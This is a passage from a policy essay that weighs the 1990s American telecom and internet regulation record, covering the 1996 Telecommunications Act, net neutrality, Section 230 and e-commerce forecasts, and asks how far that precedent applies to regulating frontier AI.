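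Gene Kimmelman, then president of the consumer group Public Knowledge, replied that policymakers of the time were building a whole regulatory framework to open that monopoly, which took "substantial government intervention". Cannon (2003) similarly concludes in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that the FCC may not have invented the internet but certainly contributed to its success.

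Much of Oxman's own evidence supports this reply. He credits cheap and nearly universal telephone service, the right to attach a modem, and equal treatment for the telephone monopoly's competitors, all of which depended on regulation. He is right that the FCC left online services alone, but they could manage without rules of their own partly because their most powerful supplier was so heavily regulated.

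Oxman also advises against regulating in response to "potential future bottlenecks". The Computer Inquiries are an awkward precedent for that advice because the FCC acted before online services had become a large industry, although the bottleneck itself, the local telephone line, already existed. By 1999 the FCC was taking a different approach to cable, declining to make cable companies open their lines to rival internet providers. Oxman pointed out that the number of cable modems had nearly doubled to a million in six months. That was good evidence that cable companies would invest without such a rule, but not of how much choice their customers would have later.

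### What supporters expected from the Telecommunications Act

By the mid-1990s, competition had reached most of the telephone business. *The U.S. Telecommunications Services Industry* (Turk and Montes, 1995), a Commerce Department study, identified local service as the only remaining monopoly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained Section 230, was meant to end that monopoly. It overrode state laws that kept competitors out and required the established local companies to connect calls with new rivals and lease them parts of their networks. In return, the seven regional "Bell" companies, which AT&T had given up in 1984, could sell long-distance service to their own local customers once they had opened their networks.

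The forecasts were very optimistic. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (1996), Ernest Hollings said that consumers would "soon" be able to choose among several local telephone companies. Larry Pressler called the bill the biggest jobs bill to pass that Congress and expected an "age of the small, nimble business". Pete Domenici cited an estimate by the President's economic advisers that deregulation would create 1.4 million service jobs by 2003. He also expected 3.4 million jobs over ten years and cited the writer George Gilder's forecast that national output would rise by as much as $2 trillion. In *Remarks on Signing the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, Clinton (1996) promised "many, many high-wage jobs".

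Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, told the Senate that if competition did not take root and grow, "then this bill will be a failure."

The administration had been more careful a year earlier. In her testimony, *Statement of Anne K. Bingaman* (Bingaman, 1995), the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division expected several hundred thousand new jobs in three years but warned there were "no guarantees" about local competition. She thought that making rivals negotiate with each monopoly, with state officials settling disputes, would be "a lawyer's dream". Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat who voted against the Act, predicted that power would become too concentrated and quoted an investment analyst who saw no reason to have seven Bell companies.

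### Competition, prices and the crash

The analyst was right about the Bells. Mergers reduced the seven companies to four by the end of 2000 and to three by the end of 2006. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought its former parent, AT&T, and took the AT&T name.

Local competition grew slowly. Brookings' *The 1996 Telecom Act Three Years Later* reports that new companies had about 2.4 per cent of local lines in late 1998, nearly all serving businesses. Their share reached almost a fifth by 2005, but about half of those lines ran over networks leased from the established companies. Congress had adopted much of the negotiation system that Bingaman warned about, and the lawsuits followed. In *Deregulating Telecommunications in Internet Time*, Speta (2004) concluded that the Act had produced more litigation and less local competition than its supporters expected.

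The forecast of lower prices was right mainly about long-distance calls, which cost roughly half as much per minute by 2003. *The Fallout From the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Wexler, 2005), a report for the campaign group Common Cause, describes a forecast that consumers would save $550 billion over ten years, including $78 billion on cable television and $32 billion on local calls. But by January 2003, cable rates had risen 47.2 per cent and local telephone rates 23.2 per cent, while consumer prices in general had risen 17.4 per cent. After inflation, cable cost about a quarter more and local service about 5 per cent more. Part of the increase in cable prices paid for additional channels.

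The Act did set off a rush of investment. New companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and many relied on a popular claim, which Simon repeated in 1998, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T, found that it was only about doubling each year. Companies had built far more long-distance capacity than anyone needed, and many collapsed between 2000 and 2002. WorldCom, which had hidden its losses through accounting fraud, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

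Telecommunications companies shed about 500,000 jobs between 2001 and 2003 and lost about $2 trillion in market value. Wexler compares that loss with the forecast of $2 trillion in extra output, but a fall in share prices is not a fall in output. Much of the lost value had also appeared only during the boom. The forecasts of economy-wide jobs and output can't be tested because nobody knows how the economy would have done without the Act.

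Critics blamed the crash on opposite causes. Wexler blames it partly on the Bells' refusal to let competitors into their local networks. The Economic Policy Institute's *FCC Policies Stymie Telecom Industry* (2004) announced a study that partly blamed the loss of 380,000 jobs on the burdens the Act placed on the Bells. Telecommunications shares also crashed in Europe, where the rules were different, so neither explanation can account for most of what happened.

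The longer investment record doesn't suggest that the Act transformed investment. The economist John Mayo counts more than $2 trillion of private investment since the Act (Jamison 2026, in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, American Enterprise Institute), or about $67 billion a year over 30 years. The Clinton administration had put private telecommunications investment at more than $50 billion a year in 1993, before three decades of inflation. The two figures may not cover the same companies.

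### The end of line sharing and the rise of cable and mobile

In 1999 the FCC extended the leasing rules to broadband. A competitor could rent just the high-frequency part of a telephone line for DSL, while the telephone company carried voice calls on the rest. A court struck down this line-sharing rule in 2002, and the FCC phased it out from 2003. In 2005 the FCC exempted telephone companies' broadband service from the Computer Inquiry rules. After a one-year transition, those companies no longer had to sell broadband lines to independent internet providers.

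Most households then had to buy internet service from whoever owned a wire to their home. In 2014 the FCC's chairman said that about three-quarters of homes had at most one provider offering 25 megabits per second, a speed the FCC soon made its standard for broadband. A dial-up customer in 1999 could usually choose from at least four providers.

Defenders of the Act reply that these comparisons measure competition in the wrong place. Jamison argues that the law worked where it removed legal barriers and failed where it tried to manage competition by making companies share networks. Hollings had expected cable companies to become major telephone providers "soon", and they did about a decade later. About three-quarters of American adults now rely on mobile phones and have no landline at home. Mobile companies also sell home broadband and had more than 13 million such customers by late 2025.

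*Economic and Political Consequences of the 1996 Telecommunications Act* made an early version of this defence. It found modest gains in competition, as well as evidence from share prices that the big mergers were associated with benefits for consumers.

The defence is convincing for telephone calls but less so for broadband, because many homes waited years for a second fast connection, and two of the three largest mobile companies, AT&T and Verizon, are descendants of the Bells. It also relies on regulation more than Jamison's contrast suggests. A cable company could sell telephone service only because the established company had to connect the cable company's calls. That duty lasted, but the duty to lease lines led to constant litigation. Hollings's forecast was therefore partly right, since people did get a choice of telephone company, but late and mostly without leased lines.

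### Net neutrality and the Sixth Circuit

A dial-up customer who disliked one provider could call another. Once cable and telephone companies sold the wire and the internet service together, many customers lost that option. Net neutrality rules were meant to protect them instead by stopping a provider from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or charging websites for faster delivery. Ehrlich (2014), in *A Brief History of Internet Regulation*, dismissed both net neutrality and network sharing as leftovers from outdated thinking about telephones.

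The legal dispute was about two categories in the 1996 Act. A "telecommunications service" is subject to common carriage, and an "information service" is not. These categories closely follow the FCC's older division between basic and enhanced services. That division was easy to apply when one company supplied the telephone line and another the internet access, but with broadband the same company supplies both.

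The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in 2005. The FCC then tried twice to require equal treatment of internet traffic without changing the classification, and courts rejected both attempts. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted full net neutrality rules. It repealed them in 2017 under Chairman Ajit Pai and restored them in 2024.

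On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the restored rules. Courts had previously let the FCC choose any reasonable reading of the Act, but the Supreme Court had ended that deference six months before. The Sixth Circuit therefore decided for itself that broadband is an information service, because it lets customers retrieve and use information stored elsewhere. Supporters of the rules had argued that customers mainly buy transmission, and the FCC had classified DSL lines as a telecommunications service in 1998. The ruling kept the FCC from bringing back the rules by reclassifying broadband unless Congress changed the law or the Supreme Court disagreed. State laws such as California's remained in force.

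### Are cloud computing, chips and data like telephone lines?

Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when Congress passed the 1996 Act, wants a similar commission for AI. In the same collection, Jamison warns that such a commission would write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry. Their disagreement over telephone competition is relevant to AI developers only if they depend on a supplier the way dial-up providers depended on the telephone company.

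Amazon, Microsoft and Google resemble the telephone companies in one respect. They rent computing power to AI developers while also building AI models or owning stakes in companies that do. They could give rivals worse terms or use cloud profits to undercut them, as the FCC feared telephone companies would do in data services. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that these companies' partnerships with leading AI developers could limit other developers' access to computing power and make it harder for the developers in the partnerships to switch suppliers.

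The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed the closest equivalent to the Computer Inquiries. They would consider making cloud companies serve AI developers on equal terms and separating cloud businesses from businesses that compete with their customers. They also suggest a public supplier of computing power.

Governments have taken narrower steps. Since September 2025 the European Union has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and it will ban switching fees from January 2027. In the United States, the Senate voted in 2025 to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress left the requirement out of the final defence law. It would have given some customers priority rather than ensuring equal treatment for all.

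The clearest access order so far concerns data. A federal judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, and in September 2025 he ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. The order remedies one company's conduct and does not set a general rule for AI data. Most training data also comes from many sources, and the main obstacles to using it are often copyright and privacy.

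The comparison with telephone lines is weaker in other ways. AT&T's network was private property too, but government had protected its monopoly for decades and let it recover its costs from customers. Cloud companies built their data centres at their own risk and compete with one another. A household could not switch to a different telephone line, but large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing power from several companies. Chips are closer to a bottleneck, because Nvidia sells most advanced AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them for Nvidia and most of its rivals. But Google and Amazon design their own chips, which gives developers some alternative to Nvidia.

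Scarcity would also make equal access harder to define. Another call to an internet provider seldom stopped anyone else from using the network, but a chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. If there are too few chips, a regulator enforcing equal terms must decide whether to allocate them by price, waiting time or need. Cloud companies may also need to give discounts to customers who sign long contracts, because those contracts help pay for new data centres.

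Smaller developers can depend on a supplier more than these arguments suggest. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf survived because it could offer its users other companies' models. Under telephone regulation, a telephone company could not have cut off an internet provider because a rival planned to buy it.

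Full common carriage would also conflict with AI safety policy. A duty to serve everyone would make it harder for a cloud company to refuse a customer it considered reckless, and chip sellers are already expected to consider who will use their chips under the November 2026 export rule. A narrower rule could avoid most of this problem by requiring a dominant cloud company to offer outside developers the same terms as its own AI division, while letting it refuse any customer on published safety grounds. The company would have to apply those grounds to its own division too, or it could use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors.

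## Whether light regulation caused the American internet's growth

American companies dominate much of the internet, and supporters of light regulation credit the policy. They argue that the Clinton administration forecast a boom if government held back, that government mostly did hold back, and that the boom came. Checking the forecasts is fairly easy, but showing that the policy caused the growth is much harder.

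### Forecasts of online commerce

In its 1997 Framework, the White House expected online commerce to reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century", but said it would achieve its full potential only if governments took a non-regulatory approach. The next year, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, cited analysts who expected businesses to trade more than $300 billion a year with one another over the internet by 2002. The department's economists made no forecast of their own because nobody yet had reliable statistics.

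Private forecasts of e-commerce in 2002 differed widely. The research firm Forrester predicted $327 billion in trade between businesses (Redmond Channel Partner, *Forrester*, 1998). A rival firm, eMarketer, expected $268 billion between businesses and $26 billion in sales to consumers (Nicholls, *Consumer E-Commerce Will Jump to $26 Billion by 2002*, 1998). *E-Commerce to Reach $28 Billion This Year* (Nicholls, 1998), published three months later, reported a third firm's forecast of only $102 billion in total.

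| What analysts or officials forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All online commerce, 2000 (made in 1997) | Tens of billions of dollars | About $28 billion in retail sales alone |
| Online retail, 2000 (made in 1997) | $7 billion at the low end | About $28 billion |
| Online retail, 2002 (made in 1999) | $40–80 billion | $44 billion |
| Internet trade between businesses, 2002 (made in 1997–98) | More than $300 billion | $1,072 billion including private networks; perhaps $150 billion without them |

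The retail forecasts proved right, except for the cautious ones, which were too low. Henry, Cooke and colleagues reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (1999) that by June 1999 analysts had raised their projections for 2002 to between $40 billion and $80 billion, and actual sales fell near the bottom of that range. The first official count, given in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*, put online retail sales for 1999 at $15 billion, already twice the low forecast for 2000. Even the boldest figure in the 1998 report, $115 billion within five to eight years, was about right for 2006, though its source had simply assumed that online shopping would grow as large as mail order.

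The forecast for trade between businesses is harder to judge. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* gives $1,072 billion for 2002, more than three times the forecast. But that total includes orders sent over private networks, which large companies had used since the 1970s, while the forecast covered only the internet. Including those orders greatly increases the total. Forrester estimated business trade on the internet at $43 billion in 1998, while the Census Bureau counted $485 billion in online shipments by manufacturers alone in 1999.

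Wholesalers made 86 per cent of their online sales in 2002 through electronic data interchange, the system that mostly ran on those private networks. The bureau published no such figure for manufacturers. If their share was the same, online sales outside electronic data interchange came to about $150 billion, half the $300 billion forecast. The estimate is rough because some data interchange had moved to the internet by then, but it suggests that the forecast was only partly borne out. Forrester's later forecast of $1.3 trillion by 2003 looks much too high.

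The dot-com crash did far more damage to share prices than to online trade. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, but online retail sales still grew by 29 per cent in 2002. ACHR News' *E-Commerce Report Says Manufacturing Leads the Way* (2002) put manufacturers' online shipments at $777 billion in 2000. Shipments fell to $724 billion in 2001, then partly recovered, though the Census Bureau changed its questionnaire between those two years, which may explain some of the fall. Forecasts of customer demand had been more accurate than investors' valuations of companies. Some of the companies were poor evidence in any case. Margherio and colleagues described how Cendant, a consumer-services company, planned to sell 95 per cent of what a household buys online, and Cendant disclosed a huge accounting fraud the same month.

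By 2025, annual online retail sales had grown to $1.23 trillion, about 28 times the 2002 figure without adjusting for inflation. That total is the sum of the four quarterly estimates from the U.S. Census Bureau (2026). Online sales reached $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) attributes almost a third of the past year's increase in retail spending to online sales. But most shopping still happens offline, with 17.1 per cent of retail sales made online in the second quarter, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

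R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) cites official figures for the whole digital economy in 2022 of $4 trillion in gross output and $2.6 trillion in value added. Gross output counts everything companies sell, so a chip is counted when the chipmaker sells it and again in the price of the computer. Value added subtracts what companies buy from one another, which makes it the right figure to compare with national income. It was 10 per cent of national income. The paper also says that Magaziner predicted $300 billion in "economic output" by 2002 and that events more than vindicated him. That prediction is almost certainly his forecast of trade between businesses, which is a different measure, so today's digital output neither confirms nor refutes it.

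### The case that policy made the difference

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute credits the Framework's principles for the boom. He says officials stopped making companies ask permission, which left entrepreneurs free to build the industry. He notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, and argues that Europe's rules drove many of its best innovators and investors to the United States. He also admits that Magaziner was too hopeful about education, democracy and the end of censorship.

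Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, an American Enterprise Institute article, gives government a larger role. He thinks platforms flourished because government kept to the few core jobs the Framework allowed it. He calls this "minimally viable regulation", meaning simple rules that officials adjust as they learn.

People who advised the early internet companies tend to credit light regulation with the internet's growth. In Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024), Larry Sonsini, who represented Google and Netscape, says light regulation was necessary for that growth. He also thinks it probably contributed to disinformation and to young people's dependence on their phones. Lawyers like Sonsini know what worried their clients, but they mostly saw American companies that succeeded under American law.

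Anupam Chander, a law professor, makes the most careful version of the argument in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). He begins with a weakness in the usual explanations. Stanford University, venture capital and California's refusal to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors may explain why Silicon Valley outgrew Boston, but they do not explain why America outgrew Europe and Asia, which also had good universities and money.

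Chander attributes the American internet's growth to Congress and the courts, which removed the legal risks of a new kind of business built on what users post. Section 230 protected it from defamation suits, the copyright safe harbour protected it from ruinous damages, and the lack of a general privacy law let it use personal data. He asks readers to imagine investors in 2005 considering a site where millions of people share text, photos and videos. If a court could hold the site responsible for all of it, a hundred-million-dollar investment might be lost to damages and legal fees.

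He also has evidence from abroad. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. In 2004, Japanese police arrested Isamu Kaneko, who had written a file-sharing program, and the courts did not finally clear him until 2011. A German court convicted the local head of CompuServe in 1998 over pornography that users could reach through the service, though he won his appeal the next year.

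Chander and R Street praise the same period for nearly opposite reasons. R Street thinks government succeeded by staying out of the way. Chander describes "a cobbled industrial policy" in which government changed the law to favour internet companies. His account of Section 230 is better, because Congress overrode ordinary state law that would have let people like Kenneth Zeran at least try to sue. He also compares the policy to a subsidy whose burden fell partly on people the new services harmed.

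The main weakness of Chander's argument is that it doesn't show that companies needed Section 230 to survive. He lists dozens of cases that companies won under the law, but many of those companies might have won without it, or lost and paid an affordable sum. Google helped fund the research, as Chander discloses. The research shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the funding makes it worth looking for evidence that doesn't depend on his choice of cases.

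### Other explanations

The United States had a long lead before any of these laws existed. Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Oracle were already world leaders, and Amazon, Yahoo and eBay started before Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996. Henry and colleagues report that the United States and Canada had 57 per cent of the world's internet users in May 1999, so a new American site had more potential customers at home than anywhere else. They also credit flat-rate local telephone calls, which depended on regulation.

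Government money mattered too. Beyond ARPANET and NSFNET, federal grants supported Mosaic, the first popular web browser, whose developers later built Netscape's browser. The National Science Foundation helped pay for the Stanford research that became Google. Public research funding cannot be the whole explanation, since American companies made most of the money from the Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, a publicly funded laboratory in Geneva.

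Venture capital helps to explain why. According to Margherio and colleagues, American funds put just under $12 billion into information-technology start-ups in 1996 and 1997. In 2000 they put about $100 billion into start-ups of all kinds, several times what European funds invested. An American company could also expand to some 280 million people who mostly shared a language, a currency and a legal system, while the European Union of 2000 had more people but 11 official languages.

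Immigrants helped start many of the companies. Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues found in 2007 that a quarter of the engineering and technology companies founded in the United States between 1995 and 2005 had at least one immigrant as a key founder, as did just over half of those in Silicon Valley. Light regulation may have attracted some of these immigrants, as R Street suggests, but so did universities, investors and jobs.

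These causes also strengthened one another, and the law may have mattered more because of them. A legal immunity does little for a company that cannot raise money, and investors may hesitate to fund a company that one lawsuit could destroy. So it makes little sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

### What other countries show

Cross-country comparisons give different answers depending on whether "success" means that people use the internet or that a country owns the companies.

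Light regulation doesn't seem to have been essential for widespread internet use. In 1998, 37 per cent of Americans had internet access at home or work, compared with 33 per cent of people in the Nordic countries, where privacy law was much stricter (Sweden had had a national data-protection law since 1973). Americans started shopping online sooner, but Britain, which kept most EU privacy law after leaving the Union, now makes more than a quarter of its retail sales online, a larger share than the United States. Part of that gap exists because the American retail total includes cars and petrol, which people mostly buy offline.

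The comparison of companies is more favourable to Chander, although it does not support every part of his argument.

| | Liability for users' posts in the 2000s | Privacy law | Foreign competitors | Large home-grown platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad immunity, except mainly for copyright | No general law | Allowed | Many |
| European Union | Protection until the host knows of illegal material | General law since 1995 | Allowed | Few |
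| China | Companies must delete what the state bans | No general law until 2021 | Often blocked | Several of the world's largest |
| South Korea | Stricter than in America | Rules for online services, then a general law in 2011 | Allowed | Naver and Kakao, mainly at home |

A European Union directive gave hosts a safe harbour in 2000, covering defamation and other unlawful material as well as copyright. Its copyright protection was close to the American one, so the largest difference was in defamation and similar claims. Those seem too small a part of the business to explain why Europe produced so few large internet companies. But member states had until January 2002 to apply the directive, and cases like the CompuServe prosecution had already given investors reason to worry.

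YouTube and Dailymotion make a closer comparison. YouTube started in California in February 2005 and Dailymotion in Paris a month later. In July 2007 a French court held Dailymotion liable for a film its users had uploaded, though higher courts later accepted that it was a protected host. YouTube was already far ahead by the time of the first ruling, and Google had bought it nine months earlier for $1.65 billion. Viacom also sued YouTube for $1 billion over copyright, and YouTube fought the suit for seven years. A rich parent company and a large home market seem to explain more of the gap than the two countries' laws do, but one pair of companies is too small a sample to settle the question.

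China shows that a country can build large platforms without protecting speech, which rules out the strongest version of the claim. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance became giants under a government that made them police their users' speech. However, China blocked Facebook and YouTube, which gave local companies a protected market of hundreds of millions of people. For years it also had weak copyright enforcement and no general privacy law, so two of the three conditions on Chander's list were partly present. China is therefore much weaker evidence on whether strict copyright or privacy rules would have stopped these companies.

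South Korea is a useful test of how much market protection and size matter. It has about 50 million people, did not shut out Google, and had stricter liability rules than the United States. Naver still became the country's leading search engine, helped by early investment in Korean-language material. Language can protect a company at home but hold it back elsewhere, which may be why Korea's platforms have rarely succeeded abroad.

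### Studies of legal change and investment

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of law by studying moments when it changed. Nobody has done this convincingly for Section 230, because it took effect across the whole country at once, when the industry was tiny.

The best-known copyright study concerns a 2008 appeals court ruling that Cablevision, a cable company, did not itself infringe copyright by storing television recordings on its own servers at customers' request. The ruling reassured companies that planned to store customers' files remotely. Josh Lerner, a Harvard economist, compared venture investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated in 2011 that it had led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

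This design is sensible because a worldwide rise in cloud computing should have affected both places. But the financial crisis began a month after the ruling and may have hurt European investment more than American investment. Amazon and other American companies were also ahead in cloud computing before the ruling. CCIA, the technology trade association, paid for the study. Even if the estimate is right, it comes to about 2 per cent of American venture investment in the period, which is large for a single ruling but far too small to explain American dominance.

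Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker studied Europe's 2002 privacy directive for electronic communications, which restricted the tracking of web users. They used 3.3 million survey responses from nearly 10,000 advertising campaigns, each of which randomly chose who saw the advertisement. They compared how much the advertisements raised people's stated intention to buy before and after the rules, in Europe and elsewhere. In Europe, the effect fell by about 65 per cent.

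Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most. Advertisements also worked as well as before on Europeans visiting foreign sites, which suggests that the law, rather than a change in European tastes, caused the drop in effectiveness. However, the study measured what people said they would buy, and banner advertisements had only a small effect to begin with. In 2012, Lerner estimated that the law had cost European online advertising companies about $249 million in venture funding over eight and a half years, or less than $30 million a year, which would not have been enough to fund a European Google.

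Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, find larger effects. In the first version of their paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman found that over the following months the number of venture deals in Europe fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 per cent. Investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law, and European venture investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users. The study also had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of Google's own clean-ups of the store.

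These studies measure the harm to companies but not people's gains in privacy. They also cover too late a period to explain how America took the lead, since Google and Facebook already dominated Europe in 2018. But they show that strict privacy rules can discourage new companies, which makes it plausible that the lack of such rules helped American start-ups earlier.

Law therefore probably explains a modest part of America's overall lead and a larger part of the lead in services built on users' posts and targeted advertising. Liability law and the copyright safe harbour mattered most to companies such as YouTube and Facebook, and weak privacy law to the advertising that funded them. Amazon's shop, Apple's phones and Microsoft's software depended much less on these rules. The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on law's contribution, or R Street's claim that policy choices produced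 the whole boom.

### Who gained, and how few companies

Users everywhere shared in the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, and the typical American user wanted about $40 to $50. National income leaves out most of that value because the service is free. Europeans use Facebook too, so a country can receive much of the benefit without being home to the company. The United States also got most of the high-paid jobs and shareholder profits.

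Magaziner expected an almost unlimited number of sellers online. He was right about sellers, since anyone can open a shop on Amazon or eBay, but a few large companies handle much of the business of connecting them with buyers. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, Amazon accounts for roughly 40% of American online retail spending, and Google, Meta and Amazon together receive more than half of American digital advertising spending.

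Light regulation of speech and privacy doesn't explain this concentration very well, because Europe has stricter rules and is dominated by the same companies. Strict privacy rules can favour the largest companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining ground relative to its rivals. By the end of 2018, websites were again using as many suppliers as before.

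Merger policy probably mattered more. American authorities let Google buy YouTube and the advertising network DoubleClick, and let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. European authorities also approved the DoubleClick and WhatsApp acquisitions. Some of these services might have failed on their own, but others might have become serious competitors. Competition was a legitimate reason for government to act under the Framework, so a stricter merger policy would have been consistent with the light-touch approach.

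## How far the 1990s precedent applies to frontier AI

Many opponents of strict AI rules cite the American internet as a precedent. Their argument has four premises, though few of them state all four:

1. American internet law was light.
2. That lightness produced the internet's benefits.
3. The harms were tolerable, or government could fix them later.
4. Frontier AI resembles the internet in the ways that matter for regulation.

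### Supporters and critics

R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), the text of a speech to the Congressional Institute, makes the clearest argument for applying the 1990s approach to AI. The speaker credited American dominance online to "the smart policy choices our nation made in the 1990s" and asked whether the country could "get policy right again". A month later, Thierer told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) that Congress had let digital technology be "born free" and should now "work the same magic for AI markets".

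Others claim less, or credit a different policy. A scholar at the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the light touch was only "part of what created an environment" in which American innovators became global leaders. In a letter to senators, the Consumer Technology Association credited America's early lead online to the "clear rules for innovation" set by Congress, by which it mainly meant Section 230. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, told the White House that the "blueprint for success is evident in our history". CCIA drew lessons for AI from the Internet Tax Freedom Act and, in its *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), asked for a "light touch approach" wherever AI raises the same issues as other industries.

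White House officials want a similar policy but often defend it on other grounds. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" would be hard on start-ups (Insurance Journal, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the agencies that already regulate medical devices and drones should handle AI in those fields (IAPP, *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*).

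The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks the 1990s set a bad precedent. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that Section 230 left technology investors "accustomed to operating untethered from law". She wants courts and state attorneys general to apply ordinary liability law to AI, and she also wants new safety laws.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when officials stretch old laws, which Congress wrote for other industries and problems, to cover new technologies. They compare this to a programmer's shortcuts, which save time now but make every later change harder. Because Congress never dealt with surveillance and market power online, they argue, AI companies now exploit both. They want a new expert agency, but Teachout says the industry itself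 is asking for a new federal agency to license large models, and thinks companies find new regulators easier to control than old ones.

The first two premises are only partly true. American law regulated websites lightly, but the government also shielded them from lawsuits and heavily regulated the telephone companies they depended on. Blair Levin, who worked at the FCC at the time, told the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in the interview *Beyond Preemption*, "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it." Light regulation probably explains a modest part of America's overall internet lead, and more of its lead in services built on users' posts and targeted advertising.

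### Were the internet's harms tolerable?

Juan Londono of Cato denies that the light touch was a mistake. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he argues that stricter rules would have been disastrous because nobody could predict how people would use the network. But he is wrong that no lawmaker or regulator 30 years ago expected "robust e-commerce markets". The Clinton administration was drafting its framework for electronic commerce in 1996. When President Clinton announced it in 1997, he predicted that the internet would produce hundreds of billions of dollars in goods and services within a few years, as R Street Institute recounts. Social media would have been a better example of an unforeseen use, since nobody described anything like it when the House debated Section 230.

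Most users seem to have found the harms tolerable, judging by how much money they would want in exchange for giving up Facebook. But the worst harms fell on a minority, including victims of impersonation, sexual extortion and trafficking, and many of them had no remedy. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) reach a similarly mixed judgement on Section 230, noting that people widely credit it with making the modern internet possible but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and endanger children's mental health. Supporters of the precedent can fairly reply that none of this was a national catastrophe, so Congress had time to correct it.

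### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such corrections tend to come late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

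In 1996 Congress tried to protect children from indecent words and pictures on the internet, but hardly anyone foresaw sexual extortion or compulsive use. Twenty years later lawmakers knew much more, but by then some of the world's largest companies had built their businesses on the existing law. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee warns that if courts wrongly extend Section 230 to AI output, the error could take "yet another generation to correct".

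The table below shows how long Congress took to respond to six problems, counting from an event that clearly brought each one to officials' attention.

| Problem | Starting event | Federal law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for services that moderated posts | *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, May 1995 | Section 230, February 1996 | Under nine months |
| Websites collecting children's data | FTC report, June 1998 | COPPA, October 1998 | Four months |
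| Junk email | First bills in Congress, 1997 | CAN-SPAM Act, December 2003 | About six years |
| Trafficking advertisements | Craigslist's agreement with state attorneys general, November 2008 | FOSTA, April 2018 | More than nine years |
| Intimate images posted without consent | California's criminal law, October 2013 | Right to sue the person responsible, March 2022; duty on platforms to remove images, May 2025 | More than eight years; more than eleven years |
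| Websites collecting adults' data | FTC's request for a law, May 2000 | None | More than 26 years so far |

Choosing the starting events involves some judgement, and six cases are too few to prove a pattern. Still, Congress acted within a year only twice, with Section 230, which online services wanted, and with COPPA, a narrow law about young children. The long delays came when a law would have restricted something companies already relied on.

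A new law did not always fix the problem either. Victims won no damages under FOSTA in its first three years, and children avoided COPPA's protections by typing a false birth date. Courts, state legislatures and the FTC filled some of the gaps, but the large verdicts and settlements over social media came only in 2026.

Waiting also had benefits. The early laws and proposals included a ban on indecency that might have sent people to prison for discussing birth control, and a plan to store copies of everyone's encryption keys. Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. CCIA complains that the United States has no regular process for checking whether a regulation works after it takes effect, and suggests copying the continual reviews that manufacturers use for quality control. Congress could review exemptions the same way. Section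 230, for example, had no review date, so nobody had to show that it was still working as intended.

The third premise is therefore true only in a weak form. The country could survive the internet's harms, but Congress usually corrected them late or not at all.

### Speed of change

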